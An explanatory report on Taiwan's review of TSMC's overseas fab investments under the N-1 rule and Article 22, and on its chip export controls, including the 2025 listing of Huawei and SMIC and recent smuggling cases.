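# Taiwan's limits on TSMC's overseas technology and its chip export controls

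## What Taiwan is protecting and which controls it has

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and it makes its newest ones in Taiwan. The Taiwanese government wants to keep it that way. It reviews TSMC's plans for factories abroad, and its "N-1 rule" requires those factories to use technology at least one generation behind the company's best in Taiwan. The government also controls what Taiwanese firms may sell to certain foreign buyers. In June 2025 it added two Chinese companies to its restricted list, Huawei, which designs phones, network equipment and AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The United States is pressing Taiwan on both policies because it wants TSMC to make more of its chips in America and wants fewer advanced chips in China.

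### What TSMC does

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Nvidia, Apple and AMD own no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. They send TSMC finished designs, which it produces in volume. According to its annual report, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which used figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce. Samsung's foundry business came second with 5.9 percent and SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. A customer who lost access to TSMC could not soon find equivalent manufacturing elsewhere. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive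 C.C. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to full volume.

### Nodes and generations

A node is a named chipmaking process, such as N3 or N2. The number once referred to a length on the chip, in nanometres for N names and tenths of a nanometre for A names, so A16 means "1.6 nanometres". No part of the chip is that size any more, and the names now only show the order of the nodes. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and the transistors run faster or use less power.

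A generation is a major step between nodes, which TSMC calls a "full-node" step. Between these steps, the company sells refinements of its existing node. For example, it followed N3 with N3E, N3P and N3X, which are all still N3 technology.

A new node requires more redesign than a refinement of an existing one, as TSMC's planned A14 node and its refinement A13 show. Compared with N2, TSMC expects A14 to run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power, or to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, with close to 20 percent more transistors in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) explains that chip designers need new tools, circuit libraries and methods to get those gains. A13 reduces A14's area by about 6 percent, and designers can reuse their A14 work almost unchanged.

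| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | Relation to earlier nodes |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | Since 2022 | Full generation after N5 |
| N2 | Since the fourth quarter of 2025 | Full generation after N3 |
| A16 | Due in 2027; one report had late 2026 | N2 technology with a new power supply |
| A14 | Due in 2028, after trial production in 2027 | Full generation after N2 |

The N2 date comes from Wei's remarks on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, transcribed in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Wei named Hsinchu and Kaohsiung as the production sites and repeated the 2028 date for A14.

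The date for A16 is less certain. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, said at the company's April 2026 symposium that the process would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would begin in 2027, because the timing depends on customers' products. In August the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported that production would start in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 李's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. Zhang's date is better because it comes from the company and separates the process being ready from the start of volume production.

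A16 is also hard to classify by generation. It moves the power-supply wiring to the back of the chip, which TSMC has not done before in a production node. It is 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P, a refined N2, or uses 15 to 20 percent less power. That gain is well above what A13 adds to A14 but less than a full generational step. Yet TSMC built A16 on the N2 process and its design rules, with the same type of first-generation nanosheet transistor. On that engineering description, A16 belongs to the N2 family despite its name. The classification matters legally because it determines when an overseas N2 fab falls one generation behind. If A16 counts as a generation, that happens as soon as A16 runs in Taiwan. Otherwise, it happens only with A14 in 2028.

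TSMC keeps its land in Taiwan for new nodes because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams, TrendForce reports. The overseas fabs would therefore lag somewhat behind Taiwan even without government rules, so it takes care to tell how much of the present gap is due to policy.

### Why AI systems need the leading nodes

Training and running a large AI model both take vast numbers of simple calculations, done in parallel. Data centres do this work on thousands of specialised chips, and electricity supply often limits how many they can run. A chip that needs 25 percent less power for the same work lets an operator do about a third more work on the same supply, leaving aside cooling and other overheads. A chip with more transistors can also do more calculations before it has to send data to another chip, which takes time and energy.

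AI has changed how TSMC plans its nodes. One line, which includes N2, A14 and A13, is mainly for phones and personal devices and has a new release every year. A second line is for AI and other heavy computing and has a new release every two years, according to Tom's Hardware. It includes A16 and its successor, A12, which is due in 2029. AI chips draw very large currents, and on a conventional chip the power and signal lines share limited space on the front. Moving the power lines to the back frees that space and reduces voltage loss.

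TSMC's revenue has moved in the same direction. High-performance computing, the category in which TSMC counts AI chips, brought in 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21 percent for smartphones. However, most AI chips do not yet use the newest node, N2. In the second quarter, AI server chips kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full, as 蘇 reports, while N2 had only begun to earn revenue, reaching 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter. An overseas fab one generation behind Taiwan can therefore still make the kind of AI chip that data centres are buying now. The N-1 rule keeps production of the next chips in Taiwan for a time but does much less to stop current chips from being made overseas.

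After fabrication, an AI processor still needs advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts it beside stacks of fast memory, mainly using a method called CoWoS. A country with a leading-edge fab but no advanced packaging still has to send its wafers elsewhere to get usable AI chips.

### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

Published figures for Taiwan's share range from under half to 90 percent, mostly because they measure different things. TSMC's 72.5 percent does not measure Taiwan's share, because it is one company's share of revenue, covers old nodes as well as new ones, and includes fabs abroad.

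Politicians and journalists most often put Taiwan's share of the world's "high-end" chips at 90 percent. Taipei Times (2024) printed that figure without saying which chips count as high-end. TrendForce's estimates for 2023, published by Semiconductor Digest, give Taiwan 68 percent of world capacity at 16/14 nanometres and finer, and nearly 80 percent at 7 nanometres and finer, the range in which chipmakers began to use extreme ultraviolet light to print their patterns. Taiwan's share rises as the definition narrows, so 90 percent is plausible for the newest nodes but too high for "advanced chips" in general. TrendForce expected the 68 percent share to fall to 60 percent by 2027.

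TSMC's own accounts are more reliable for late 2026. N3 and N2 together earned 41 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, and that production is in Taiwan. According to the schedule 张 records, TSMC's first overseas N3 line, at its second Arizona fab, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and a Japanese line should follow in 2028. Samsung and Intel make comparable chips in South Korea and the United States, so Taiwan's share of the world total is below 100 percent.

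In February 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) estimated that Taiwan would have about 85 percent of production below 5 nanometres in 2030 and the United States 15 percent, moving to 80 and 20 percent by 2036, according to TrendForce (2026). Each pair adds up to 100, which leaves no room for Samsung's Korean fabs, so the figures make sense only as a split of TSMC's own output, not as shares of the world market. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, expected less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced processes to be in the United States when President Trump's term ends in January 2029, as Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026) reported. Both forecasts predate July 2026, when TSMC added 100 billion dollars to its Arizona plans, so they may understate the American share.

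Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* cites an older forecast from the US Semiconductor Industry Association that gave Taiwan only 47 percent and the United States 28 percent in 2032. That forecast covered all chipmakers and all chips below 10 nanometres. The 47 and 80 percent figures do not conflict, because a country can lose share in advanced chips overall while one company keeps its best lines at home.

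### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese see this concentration as a form of defence, and a popular nickname for TSMC is "the sacred mountain that protects the nation". The usual English term for this defence is the "silicon shield". The journalist Craig Addison used it at least as early as September 2000, in an opinion article for the International Herald Tribune, and published a book under the same title the next year.

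The term "silicon shield" covers two claims. The first is that attacking Taiwan would do China more harm than its leaders are willing to accept, because China's economy depends on Taiwanese chips and on a world economy that also depends on them. China bought more than $100 billion worth of chips from Taiwan in 2021. The second is that the United States has its own reason to come to Taiwan's aid, because American companies cannot get their best chips anywhere else.

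Either claim could be true without the other, and different policies bear on each. A TSMC fab in Arizona reduces American dependence on Taiwan, and so weakens Washington's reason to intervene, but it does little to reduce China's dependence. Export controls against China leave American dependence unchanged, but they reduce China's purchases from Taiwan and give it more reason to build its own industry. A government that limits TSMC's overseas fabs and also blocks sales to Huawei is thus protecting American dependence on Taiwan while somewhat weakening China's. Whether either form of dependence has ever prevented a war is disputed.

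### The laws and the agencies

A government that wants to keep an industry at home can try to control the capital and factories that go abroad, the know-how that leaves with people or under licence, and the goods that firms sell to foreign buyers. Taiwan has a different main law for each.

| What leaves Taiwan | Main law | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and factories | Statute for Industrial Innovation, Article 22 | MOEA, Department of Investment Review |
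| Know-how | National Security Act | National Science and Technology Council for the list of technologies; investigators and prosecutors for cases |
| Goods | Foreign Trade Act, Article 13 | MOEA, International Trade Administration |

Article 22, which the legislature amended in 2025, controls capital and factories by requiring the ministry's approval for certain overseas investments. Investments in China come under a separate, older law, the Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area, which also covers technology licences to Chinese firms.

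The National Security Act protects know-how by making it a crime to steal or pass on trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for the benefit of China or another foreign power, with up to twelve years in prison. The government's list of these technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and finer. The law works mostly by deterrence, since prosecutors usually act after a secret has been passed on, whereas the ministry can refuse a factory before construction begins. The law also does not stop engineers from taking general skill and experience to a new employer.

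The Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get a permit before shipping "strategic high-tech commodities", a category that covers technology as well as physical products. A technical file sent abroad can therefore fall under both the export rules and the secrecy rules. The ministry's entity list, which includes Huawei and SMIC, is part of these export controls.

### How US rules reach TSMC

TSMC has to obey American export controls as well as these Taiwanese laws, so people often confuse the two. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), the US Commerce Department can require a licence for goods made outside the United States if their maker used certain American technology, software or equipment and the goods are going to a restricted buyer, destination or use. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan rely on American machines and software, so the company may need a US licence to sell a chip that never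 enters the United States.

If a Chinese company orders an AI chip that TSMC makes in Tainan, the shipment has to satisfy Taiwan's export rules and may also need an American licence under the FDPR. A permit from one government does not replace a permit from the other. If TSMC makes the chip in Arizona and ships it directly to China, the Foreign Trade Act does not apply because nothing leaves Taiwan. American export controls cover that chip as an ordinary US export, without the FDPR. If the Arizona wafer goes to Taiwan for packaging first, the finished chip is also a Taiwanese export, and both countries' rules apply.

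## How an overseas TSMC fab is approved and how the N-1 rule is applied

The MOEA's Department of Investment Review, which must approve TSMC's fabs abroad, decides on each transfer of capital separately, not on the company's whole plan for a country. The law it applies does not mention nodes. The N-1 rule comes from statements by ministers, who have described it differently from year to year.

### Article 22

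The legislature rewrote Article 22 on 18 April 2025 but let the Cabinet decide when the new version would take effect. Taipei Times reported when the amendment passed that, under the old version, a company needs advance approval for any overseas investment above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million at the time). Every modern fab costs far more than that.

The new version adds other grounds for requiring approval. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs' English text, a company must apply before investing if the investment is going to "a certain country or region", involves "a certain industry or technology", or reaches a certain amount. For other overseas investments, it only has to report afterwards.

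Once a company applies, the ministry consults the other agencies concerned. It may refuse all or part of the investment, or approve it with conditions, on any of these grounds:

- The investment affects national security.
- It harms Taiwan's economic development.
- It affects the government's compliance with a treaty or international agreement.
- The company has broken labour rules and caused a major dispute that is still unresolved.

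The labour ground has little to do with chips. According to Lee's *Corporate Double Exposure* (2025), the example in the legislative papers is a company that closes factories in bad faith and moves its capital abroad.

If the overseas business meets one of the four grounds after TSMC has built the fab, the ministry may order the company to correct the problem or, in serious cases, to withdraw the investment. The ministry could use this power if TSMC won approval for one node and later installed a newer one.

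The penalties are in a new Article 67-3. A company that invests without approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million, and the ministry may order it to stop or withdraw. If it misses the deadline, the fine rises to between NT$500,000 and NT$10 million, and the ministry can impose it repeatedly. The higher range also applies to a company that ignores a condition or a withdrawal order. NT$10 million is about $310,000, which would not deter a company moving $20 billion. The more serious deterrents are the withdrawal order and the harm TSMC would do itself by defying the government that supplies its land, water and power.

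### Whether the new version is in force

The Chinese text promulgated on 7 May 2025 lets the Cabinet (Executive Yuan) decide when Articles 22 and 67-3 take effect. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), lawyers at the Taipei firm Lee and Li, wrote in their guide *Taiwan Trends and Developments* that the new Article 22 had not taken effect and that the NT$1.5 billion threshold still applied. They expected the ministry to define the countries, technologies and amounts only after the article took effect. Unless the Cabinet has since set a date, a fab application in late 2026 still falls under the old threshold, and the new fines do not apply.

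The ministry could already refuse a fab before the amendment. In March 2025, a month before the vote, Economic Affairs Minister J.W. Kuo told legislators that he would not let TSMC invest in the United States if the investment threatened national security or economic development (Zafar, *TSMC’s $100 Billion Made In America Plan Will Need Economic Ministry’s Approval*). The amendment moves those grounds into the statute and adds penalties and powers over existing fabs.

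The ministry published its draft amendment, which covered Articles 22 and 67-3, on 5 October 2024, according to Deloitte Taiwan. The government therefore did not write the amendment in response to TSMC's March 2025 pledge to invest $100 billion in the United States.

### Where the N-1 rule comes from

Neither Article 22 nor Article 67-3 contains "N-1" or any other test based on nodes or generations. The implementing rules could include one, but the ministry had not issued them when Mao and colleagues wrote.

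The idea of a generation gap is older and comes from Taiwan's rules on investment in China. In 2002 the ministry issued guidelines for chip and display-panel factories there. Lee explains that they require a task force on key technology, which may include the security agencies, to review certain investments. In 2015 the ministry began to allow Taiwanese companies to build fabs in China for 12-inch wafers, the size modern fabs use, if the process was at least one generation behind the company's own in Taiwan. TSMC got approval for its Nanjing fab on those terms the next year. Those rules cover only China, so they cannot block a fab in Arizona or Japan.

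For other countries, officials have only made statements, and these conflict. In November 2024 Kuo told legislators that TSMC could not yet make 2-nanometre chips abroad because Taiwan had rules to protect its technology. In January 2025 he called these "old rules" and said that private companies should make their own business decisions. After TSMC announced its American pledge in March, the presidential office promised that the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan, according to NDTV's *Taiwan Will Keep Most Advanced Chip Technology At Home* (2025). The National Development Council, the Cabinet's planning agency, confirmed the N-1 rule later that month, and Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed it in April.

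N-1 is best understood as a guide to how the ministry will use its discretion. Kuo appeared to set it aside in January with a remark to reporters, which a minister could not do with a statute. N-1 can still decide a case, since the ministry could refuse an N2 fab on national security grounds, citing the lack of a generation gap with TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. But TSMC would break no law by proposing such a fab.

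There is even less evidence for the N-2 rule. It appeared in press reports in December 2025, and a month later Zuhair's *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking* described it as still in effect. Yet in July 2026, when TSMC added another $100 billion to its American plans, the Cabinet and the ministry promised only to keep the most advanced technology and most of the capacity in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) mentions neither N-1 nor N-2 in its account of that promise. The promise is looser than either rule, because TSMC could keep it with its overseas fabs only a few months behind, or by making in Taiwan a refined version of a node that it also makes in Arizona.

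### A worked example

To apply either rule, the ministry has to decide which nodes count as generations and which date to use when comparing Taiwan's technology with the overseas fab's. No published rule settles either point, and both can change the result.

The table compares TSMC's schedule for Taiwan with its plans abroad. The last two columns show the newest node each rule would allow overseas. A16 is part of N2's generation in one column and a separate generation in the other. The table assumes that A12 relates to A14 as A16 does to N2. N5 includes N4, a refined version that the first Arizona fab already makes.

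| Year | Newest in Taiwan | Planned start overseas | Allowed if N2 and A16 are one generation | Allowed if they are two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | N2 | No new node | N-1: N3; N-2: N5 | N-1: N3; N-2: N5 |
| 2027 | A16, beside N2 | Arizona: N3, third quarter | N-1: N3; N-2: N5 | N-1: N2; N-2: N3 |
| 2028 | A14 | Kumamoto: N3 | N-1: A16; N-2: N3 | N-1: A16; N-2: N2 |
| 2029 | A12, beside A14 | Arizona: N2 and A16, around the end of the decade | N-1: A16; N-2: N3 | N-1: A14; N-2: A16 |
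| 2030 | Nothing newer announced | As for 2029 | As for 2029 | As for 2029 |

All these plans meet the N-1 rule if the ministry compares the nodes when production starts. Arizona's N3 line will be one generation behind N2 in 2027. By the time Arizona makes N2 and A16, Taiwan will probably have been making A14 for a year or more.

The results under N-2 are less certain. If A16 counts as part of N2's generation, Arizona's N3 line fails in 2027 because it is only one generation behind. If A16 is a separate generation, the line passes only if A16 is in volume production in Taiwan by the third quarter. Kumamoto's N3 line faces a similar problem in 2028, when it has to wait until A14 is running in Taiwan if N2 and A16 are one generation.

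The largest difference is for N2 in Arizona. If A16 counts as a separate generation, N-2 allows N2 there from 2028. Otherwise TSMC has to wait for the full generation after A14. TSMC has not announced a date for that generation, but its full generations now come about three years apart, so 2031 is a reasonable guess. Whether N-2 would disrupt TSMC's American plans therefore depends largely on how the ministry classifies A16.

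The date of the test matters as much. Suppose TSMC applies in 2026 to fund an N2 fab that will open in 2029. The fab fails N-1 if the ministry compares nodes at approval, because N2 is then the newest node in Taiwan, but passes if it compares them at first production, because Taiwan will have A14 by then. A test at approval would limit the fab to N3, which will be two full generations behind in 2029, so N-1 at approval is about as strict as N-2 at first production.

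The ministry's past decisions are inconsistent with applying the N-1 rule as of the approval date. In June 2024 it approved $5 billion for TSMC's American subsidiary, TSMC Arizona. TSMC had already told investors that its second Arizona fab would make both 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips, with volume production in 2028, according to Wang, in *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment*. Because N3 was then the newest node in production in Taiwan, both nodes would have failed N-1 on the day of approval. Either the ministry applies the rule as of the date a fab is expected to start production, or it did not apply the rule to that investment.

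Plans can also change after approval. On the same day in June 2024, the ministry approved $5.26 billion for TSMC's Japanese venture to build a second fab in Kumamoto, which TSMC said would make chips from 6 to 40 nanometres. TSMC now plans N3 there, two full generations beyond its 6-nanometre process. The project still passes N-1 in 2028, but the ministry based its decision on a different node. To hold TSMC to the original plan, the ministry would need a written condition or the powers over existing fabs in the new Article 22.

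### What the ministry has approved

The ministry has approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about a sixth of the $265 billion that TSMC plans to spend in Arizona. TSMC announces investment figures with the American president before the ministry has reviewed most of the money.

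The total comes from six decisions. The ministry had approved $11.5 billion before June 2024, and it added $5 billion that month and $7.5 billion later in the year. The last of these approvals brought the total to $24 billion, according to The Exchange Asia's *TSMC obtains approval for US$7.5bn investment*. On 2 July 2026 the ministry approved another $20 billion, nearly as much as all the earlier decisions combined. It therefore approved no new investment in the United States for more than a year after the March 2025 pledge.

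The US$20 billion approved in July is for a 12-inch fab and an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. The ministry left further details to TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). Without knowing the fab's process node, nobody outside the review can check the decision against the N-1 rule. Two weeks later, TSMC announced four more Arizona fabs for 2-nanometre and more advanced processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). The July approval came before that plan, and the approved amount is far too small to pay for it.

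The ministry gave its fullest explanation in June 2024. It said it approved the money because TSMC makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan, does its research and development there and keeps most of its capacity there. It added that the investments would help TSMC work with local suppliers and recruit skilled people, which would keep Taiwan's chip industry competitive. These reasons concern the company as a whole and don't specify how far a given overseas fab's technology must lag behind Taiwan's.

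The public decisions on TSMC's American investments in this record are all approvals, with no published condition about nodes. They show that the government reviews these investments, but not yet that the N-1 rule has stopped one. TSMC may have adjusted its applications in private before the ministry ruled on them, which outsiders would not see.

Some of TSMC's large approvals are for investments other than fabs. By July 2026 the ministry had also approved $30 billion for TSMC Global, a Cayman Islands company that manages TSMC's financial investments, according to Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%* (2026). That sum inflates Taiwan's outbound investment figures but transfers no chip technology. On 4 December 2026 the ministry's review committee approved ¥282 billion, about $1.9 billion, for a joint venture with Sony in Japan, according to SETN's *快訊／投審會通過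 台積合資索尼2820億日圓出海*. The venture will develop and make image sensors, which do not need the leading nodes, so the N-1 rule has little effect on it.

### Criminal protection for the technology itself

Taiwan protects its national core key technologies through the National Security Act because investment review cannot stop an employee from copying a file. The legislature added harsher penalties for economic espionage in May 2022, and *Law to combat espionage takes effect* (Chung and Liu) described them when they came into force.

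Stealing or leaking secrets in these technologies for a foreign power carries at least five years in prison. Taking the secrets to use outside Taiwan carries three to ten years, even if no foreign government is involved. According to SemiWiki, the protection covers not only the process nodes but also integrated packaging, the design of high-performance AI chips, and manufacturing with gallium nitride and silicon carbide, two materials used in power and radio chips.

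The Tokyo Electron case involved a company from a friendly country, Japan, that supplies chipmaking machines to TSMC. In August 2025 prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary, and two TSMC engineers. According to the indictment, he obtained confidential data on the 2-nanometre process from them so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win a place on TSMC's 2-nanometre lines. Prosecutors asked for sentences of fourteen, nine and seven years. In December 2025 they also charged the subsidiary with failing to prevent the offence and asked for a fine of NT$120 million, twelve times the highest single fine under Article 67-3.

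These offences punish people who take or use a secret without the owner's permission, so they do not close the gap in the N-1 rule. TSMC does not commit them when it sends its engineers and process files to its own fab in Arizona, because it owns the secrets. It still needs approval for the investment, and the technical files may need an export permit.

### The objection to discretion

Lee argues that the new system exposes companies to risk both at home, where officials have wide discretion in the review, and abroad, where other governments' rules may overlap or conflict with Taiwan's. She also warns that companies in strategic industries may become instruments of state policy, with less say over their own investments.

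The approval rules make it hard for TSMC to plan overseas fabs, because a fab takes years to build and customers choose a node well before it opens. Applicants cannot know in advance whether they will be refused on "national security" grounds, and the N-1 rule would help only if TSMC knew how the ministry counts generations and when it compares them. Kuo's two statements, made two months apart, would have led a planner to opposite conclusions about N2.

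The government defends the review on the grounds that a company's interests can differ from Taiwan's. The legislature said the amendment was meant to stop an outflow of critical technology that could weaken Taiwan's industry, and the ministry said it would help keep crucial technologies in Taiwan. A practical argument for leaving nodes out of the statute is that any node written into it would be out of date within a few years.

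The objection about planning still stands, because the ministry could define a generation and fix the date of the test without naming any node. It could do so in the implementing rules, which must specify which technologies and amounts need approval anyway. Until it does, the government has more room to negotiate with TSMC and Washington, but TSMC has to plan under uncertainty.

So far, though, officials have used their discretion in TSMC's favour. When the company announced its American plan in March 2025, Premier Cho said the government had stayed in close touch with TSMC but learned that the deal was final only from the announcement, Taipei Times reported. His Cabinet endorsed the expansion and promised a thorough legal review. By then TSMC had publicly committed to the plan beside the American president, so a refusal would have been a diplomatic decision as well as an industrial one.

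## How sales to Huawei, SMIC and other Chinese buyers are controlled

Taiwan controls the sale of goods to Chinese buyers through the Foreign Trade Act, separately from its review of overseas fabs. A seller needs a permit if the goods or the buyer is on a government list, or if the deal looks suspicious. Shipping without a required permit always breaks the law, but it is a crime only for certain goods and destinations. For China, the criminal ban covers twelve kinds of chipmaking equipment. In early December 2026, it did not cover chips or servers.

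### The steps for an exporter

An exporter first checks the goods against the ministry's control lists of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). The main list for the chip industry covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

The exporter then checks the buyer against the entity list and looks for the warning signs in *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), the ministry's definition of SHTC. The buyer may refuse to say what the product is for, or turn down routine installation and training. The final recipient may be a freight company, or the shipping route may make no commercial sense. Any one of these signs makes the goods SHTC, even if they aren't on a control list.

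To export strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), a company applies for a permit from the International Trade Administration, the trade office of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require the contract papers and a written assurance of the end use from the buyer or the buyer's government. If the exporter is re-exporting imported goods and the country they came from requires its own approval, the exporter normally has to submit that approval too. A standard permit lasts six months and can cover several shipments.

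An ordinary application takes three working days, according to the flowchart *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024) from Taiwan's trade office (貿易署). A listed buyer triggers a longer review, with stages of ten or fifteen working days. Other agencies check whether the product suits the declared use, and Taiwan's offices abroad may investigate the buyer. The trade office also gathers the views of an American unit that helps with the checks. Officials then decide whether the sale carries a risk of weapons proliferation. The trade office can still approve a sale to a listed buyer.

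The penalty for shipping without a permit depends on the destination. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), an unlicensed shipment to a "restricted region" can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $92,500). Unlicensed shipments elsewhere carry only administrative penalties: a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a trading suspension of up to a year, or loss of the company's trader registration.

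The ministry treats mainland China as a restricted region for the twelve kinds of equipment, including lithography machines, etchers and ion implanters, and as an unrestricted destination for all other strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC).

| Shipment to China without a permit | Does Taiwan require a permit? | Heaviest penalty in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Etching machine to SMIC | Yes | Five years in prison and a fine |
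| Photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, to SMIC | Yes, because of the buyer | Fine of NT$3 million, suspension or loss of registration |
| Office chairs to Huawei | Yes, because of the buyer | Same as for photoresist |
| AI server to an unlisted company | Only if it is on a control list or the deal is suspicious | Same as for photoresist if it needed a permit; otherwise none |

Until 2012, employees who shipped any listed goods to China without a permit risked up to five years in prison. That year, the government decided to remove this liability for all listed goods except the twelve kinds of equipment, according to Shih (2012), *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*.

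### Whether a listing covers every product

Press reports differ on which goods the June 2025 listing covers. Companies need approval to ship "anything" to a listed buyer, according to Taipei Times (2025). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) also describes the requirement as covering "any products", but MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) describes it as covering only "controlled items".

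Under the ministry's definition, goods on no control list still count as strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) if the buyer is on the entity list. An exporter therefore needs an SHTC permit even to sell Huawei office chairs. The trade office's (經濟部國際貿易局) training slides, *戰略性高科技貨品(Strategic High-Tech Commodities, SHTC)輸出入規定暨實務* (2018), also place the entity list under "catch-all" control, which applies because of the user or the use, whatever the product.

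Under the definition, listing a company does not automatically cover the companies it owns. An unlisted subsidiary comes under the catch-all only if the ministry has named it to the exporter or the deal shows a warning sign.

### The June 2025 listing

On 10 June 2025 the trade office added 601 entities to the list, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, bringing the total to 10,844. The office made no announcement, and Taipei Times reported the change after the new version appeared on the office's website. The ministry confirmed it on 15 June.

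The ministry cited national security and weapons proliferation as its reasons. The other new entries came from countries including Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The trade office said it draws on the lists of the United Nations Security Council and friendly governments. Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim said in July that export controls were meant to stop technology made in Taiwan from being used against Taiwan's security, as Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Aims to Ensure Its Security With Tech Export Controls* (2025) reported.

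Beijing's response was mostly verbal. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accusing Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". On 9 July 2025 China put eight Taiwanese organisations on its own export control list, the first on that list from outside the United States. *中国が輸出管理規制ユーザーリストに台湾企業等を掲載* (CISTEC, 2025) describes them as aerospace and shipbuilding bodies, including Taiwan's main maker of military aircraft. The timing suggests retaliation for the chip listing, but the choice of targets suggests China was more concerned with Taiwan's defence industry.

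### What the listing added to US controls

The listing changed little for TSMC, because American rules had already cut Huawei off from TSMC's fabs. It mattered more for Taiwanese companies that supply Chinese fabs without using American technology. Since June 2025, for example, a Taiwanese maker of cleaning chemicals has needed a Taiwanese permit to sell to SMIC. It might not have needed a US licence, because the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) applies only to foreign goods with a link to American technology.

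The listing changed less for makers of the twelve kinds of equipment, because they already needed a permit to sell to any buyer in mainland China. Its main effect on them is a longer review.

The controls apply only partly to companies that build fabs. The Foreign Trade Act covers goods and the intellectual property attached to them, so a contractor needs a permit to ship pumps, filters or piping to a Huawei plant. But the Act does not clearly cover the work of engineers who install locally bought parts.

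The best measure of the listing's effect would be the number of permits the ministry has refused, or the change in Taiwanese sales to Huawei and SMIC. Broader trade figures are a poor substitute. Taiwan's exports have shifted from China and Hong Kong towards the United States, according to 蕃新聞's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026), but American demand for AI hardware could explain that shift even without export controls. Chips and electronic components still make up more than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China.

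Prosecutions also do not show whether Taiwanese suppliers have stopped selling to the listed companies. In October 2026, prosecutors in New Taipei charged ten people over sales to Hong Kong of restricted, military-grade American chips allegedly bound for China, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026). The case does show that prosecutors are pursuing diversion.

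### A server for an unlisted buyer

Suppose a dealer in Taiwan sells a server with restricted Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that is not on any entity list. The United States has required a licence for such sales since 2022, so the dealer breaks American law without one. The buyer passes Taiwan's entity-list check, but the dealer may still need a Taiwanese permit because of the server's specifications or a suspicious shipping route. Under Taiwanese law, shipping the server without that permit is not a crime, because servers are not among the twelve kinds of equipment that are a crime to export to China without one.

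On 20 May 2026, a coast guard unit in the northern Taiwanese port of Keelung uncovered the alleged smuggling to China of high-end AI servers made by the American company Super Micro, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Taiwan's detentions that month were its first known ones of alleged chip smugglers. The authorities suspected that the group had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

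Prosecutors accused the suspects of falsifying documents. To prove that charge, they must show that the paperwork contained a false statement, which is harder than proving that the shipment took place. They could not have used the charge against a dealer who sent the same servers to the same unlisted buyer with truthful papers.

### From the June proposal to the November plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials were considering controls on AI chip sales to every customer in China, not only the listed companies. The controls would probably apply to chips above a certain processing power, as American controls do. The ministry responded and published an updated entity list on the evening of 9 June, according to TechNews's *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026). A longer entity list does not stop smugglers from using buyers that are not on it.

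On 17 June Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin said his ministry had begun to amend the relevant laws. But the changes also concerned the security agencies, the National Science and Technology Council and the finance ministry, all of which had to agree first, according to 中央社's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026).

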